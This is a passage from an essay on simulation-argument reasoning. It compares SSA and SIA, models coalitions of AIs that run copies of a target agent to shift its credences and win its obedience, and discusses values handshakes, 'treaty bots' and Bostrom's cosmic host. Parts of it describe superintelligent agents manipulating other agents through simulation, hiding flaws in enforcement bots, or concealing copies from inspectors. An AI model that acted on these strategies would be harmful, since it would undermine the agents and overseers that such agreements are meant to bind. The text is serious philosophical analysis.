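The total number of simulated minds is the same in every row, but the probability that we are simulated falls from nearly 1 in the first row to nearly 0 in the last. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a case where 1 in 10^15 simulated minds are at our stage of history from one where 1 in 10^25 are. The best guide to that share is what the coalitions want. An AI that studies how rivals arise has some reason to simulate people at our stage, but one that creates minds only for their votes or happiness has almost none.

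### How unlike minds become evidence

The table is based on the assumption that the 10^30 minds exist. Whether we should believe they exist depends partly on how we reason from our own existence.

Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. In the first, only the 10^11 original people ever exist. In the second, coalitions also create 10^30 minds, and one in 10^15 of them is like us.

Under SSA, if your reference class includes every conscious mind, you were certain to be someone like us in the quiet world but had only about a one in 10^15 chance of it in the crowded world. Finding that you are an ordinary human therefore favors the quiet world by a factor of about 10^15. Each mind unlike ours counts against the crowded world because you could have been that mind instead.

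SIA cancels this penalty. It first multiplies the odds of the crowded world by 10^19, because that world contains 10^19 times as many observers. Learning that you are human then divides the odds by 10^15, which leaves 10^4 to 1 in favour of the crowded world. The crowded world also has roughly 10^4 times as many people like us, so the minds unlike ours don't affect the result.

| Rule | Odds of the crowded world to the quiet one | Chance that you are simulated |
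|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting all conscious minds | 1 to 10^15 | 1 in 10^15 |
| SSA, counting only people like us | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SIA | 10,000 to 1 | 99.98% |

The penalty in the first row depends on the alternative being a world with few minds. Suppose the alternative also includes 10^30 minds unlike ours, perhaps aliens or happy digital beings, but no simulated humans. SSA with the widest reference class then favours the world with simulated humans by about 10,000 to 1, as SIA does, because minds like ours make up a larger share of that world.

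The penalty can also disappear if both possibilities are real. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a 50/50 quantum event that determines whether someone will exist who runs vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, and we reject SIA, we might put the chance that we are simulated at about 50%. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, both outcomes happen, in separate branches of one larger reality, so the simulations certainly exist. Simulated people then outnumber original ones even if we give their branch only half the weight. If the crowded and quiet worlds were two such branches, 99.98% of people like us would be simulated, and SSA would agree with SIA.

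If they are rival possibilities, SSA's answer still depends on which observers the reference class includes. Saad points out that the doomsday argument has a strange implication, that we could reduce the risk of catastrophe by arranging for digital minds outside our reference class to replace us. However many of them there were, we would not be surprisingly early in our own reference class, so the argument would give no reason to expect them to die out soon. The same future could therefore be nearly impossible or quite likely depending on whether the reference class includes these minds, and nobody knows how to settle that.

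### A race to copy the same agent

The competition is easier to analyse when two coalitions want to influence the same agent. The model below is an illustration, not a published result.

Coalition A runs n_A copies of the target, and coalition B runs n_B. The target knows both numbers and can't tell the copies from the original. By the indifference principle, its credence that A is simulating it should be:

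n_A / (n_A + n_B + 1)

The 1 counts the original and hardly matters once the other numbers are large. Let V be the value of the target's full obedience, and suppose each coalition gets a share of V equal to the target's credence in it. The competition is then a standard contest from economics, in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of total spending.

If the prize is worth V and both sides spend x, one more unit of spending raises a side's share by about 1/(4x), which is worth V/(4x). Each side gains by spending more until V/(4x) falls to 1, so each spends V/4. They split the prize equally, but together they have spent half its value on copies. If both had run a hundredth as many copies, they would still have split the prize almost equally, at a hundredth of the cost.

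Suppose V equals the cost of running four million copies. Each coalition runs about a million copies, and the target thinks there is a one in two million chance that it is the original. A coalition with no rival would stop at about 2,000 copies, because the target would already be 99.95% sure that this coalition was simulating it. Competition therefore makes the total number of copies about 1,000 times larger.

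| Type of contest | Spending by each side | Share of the prize | Part of the prize's value spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal sides | V/4 | 1/2 each | 1/2 |
| Two sides, A's copies cost half as much as B's | 2V/9 | 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B | 4/9 |
| Ten equal sides | 9V/100 | 1/10 each | 9/10 |

Influence may not rise in proportion to credence. If the target does whatever the side with more copies of it wants, a side with slightly more copies wins the whole prize. In the standard version of that contest, two equal sides together use up resources worth as much as the prize, on average. If the target instead compares expected rewards, a coalition can offer a larger reward rather than make more copies. If the target refuses to be swayed by anyone who copies it, the coalitions have nothing to compete for.

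Competition to control more minds also adds few people like us. Making two million copies of one powerful AI creates no ordinary humans unless the copies live among simulated people who are conscious.

### Merging instead of competing

Both coalitions would gain from an agreement to stop competing. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander (2018) describes one such agreement, which he calls a values handshake. Two superintelligences meet. One wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, and both calculate that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, both rewrite themselves as the same new AI, which wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. They avoid the damage of a war, use each resource for whichever product it suits best, and can face any third party together.

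Coalitions competing to copy a target could do the same. In the contest where A's copies take half as many resources to make, the two sides could merge with weights of two thirds and one third, the shares they would have won. Neither side would then have to create any copies, which would save resources worth four ninths of the prize.

The agreement works if the weights depend on what each side could have done. Each side then has no reason to make copies, although it still has a reason to gather resources before they meet. If the weights depend on how many minds each side already has, the agreement rewards the copying it was supposed to stop.

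Alexander extends the idea to superintelligences in different universes. They can't meet, but each predicts which others exist and what they would accept, and all of them adopt an average of their values. He suggests that strong members might give weak ones extra weight, because they would want the same treatment if they had been weak. The result would be a pact to maximise the total well-being of everyone willing to join. He published this speculation on April Fools' Day. One difficulty is that a member that could create minds with few resources could shift the total towards its own goals by creating enough minds that shared them.

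Shulman and Bostrom suggest removing this advantage by making anyone who copies themselves share their vote with the copies. If one person became 1,024 people through ten rounds of doubling, each would have 1/1,024 of a vote, though each might have a life and interests as rich as anyone's. Shulman and Bostrom hold that practical reasons can sometimes justify giving minds of equal moral status unequal political power, for instance when somebody has mass-produced them illegally. To judge whether a rule is fair to digital minds, they ask whether we would accept it for humans who could duplicate themselves.

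The parties also need a way to enforce a limit. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AIs built to carry out an agreement. Rivals could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. If the less capable side can build a good enough bot, it could instead design the bot and let the more capable side inspect it. To find hidden copies, an AI inspector could search private computers, report any violation and then erase its memory of everything else.

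Parties in different universes, or in civilisations too far apart to exchange messages, have to predict whether the others will keep to an agreement. These predictions have to be accurate because an agent that would cheat has a strong incentive to resemble one that wouldn't.

### Would a cosmic host set the rules?

In the same 2024 draft, Bostrom asks whether such agreements might already exist. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate reality at the largest scale. Its members could be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, and we may be simulated.

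The host might have norms, as countries do. Advanced civilisations might come to want similar things as they develop, or coordinate by predicting one another. Even members in conflict might prefer a common rule, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Bostrom argues that we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect such norms and to build any superintelligence to do the same.

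He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes and warns against insisting on the one we find fairest. The method used would determine what an ambitious agent has a reason to multiply.

| Votes go to | What an agent would try to increase |
|---|---|
| Each person | The cheapest minds that count as people |
| Each civilisation | Separate civilisations that share its goals |
| Each unit of available energy | Territory and fuel |
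| Each simple computer operation | Computers, whether or not they are conscious |
| Earlier civilisations more than later ones | Nothing, once the order is fixed |

Only the first two rules reward anyone for creating minds. Neither favours minds like ours, unless histories like ours need especially few resources to produce people or civilisations that count.

Critics doubt that the host would have norms. A rule that one powerful member imposes on everyone else is domination, which might give us a prudential reason to obey but a much weaker moral one. Civilisations that think in very different ways may fail to coordinate by predicting one another. Some might hide, ignore outsiders or not want to expand, and if most advanced civilisations stayed outside the host, its preferences would have less authority. Critics also object that advice to respect the host's norms is little use unless we know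 what they are. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could work out those norms better than we can.

The simulation hypothesis gives us particularly little reason to think that powerful agents share norms. If we are simulated, at least one simulator exists, but it may have no agreement with anyone. If there are many, they may be competing with each other.

Agents that are easily satisfied would have less reason to compete. Bostrom observes that most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom similarly consider giving humans 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. This would be about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants to maximise total well-being, and it might also be over 90% as good as possible for humans, because total resources would be so large.

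Agents that always want more gain much less from this kind of compromise and have the strongest reason to keep adding copies. If even a few of them stay outside the agreement, they could create most of the minds, just as a few incautious civilisations could run most of the ancestor simulations.
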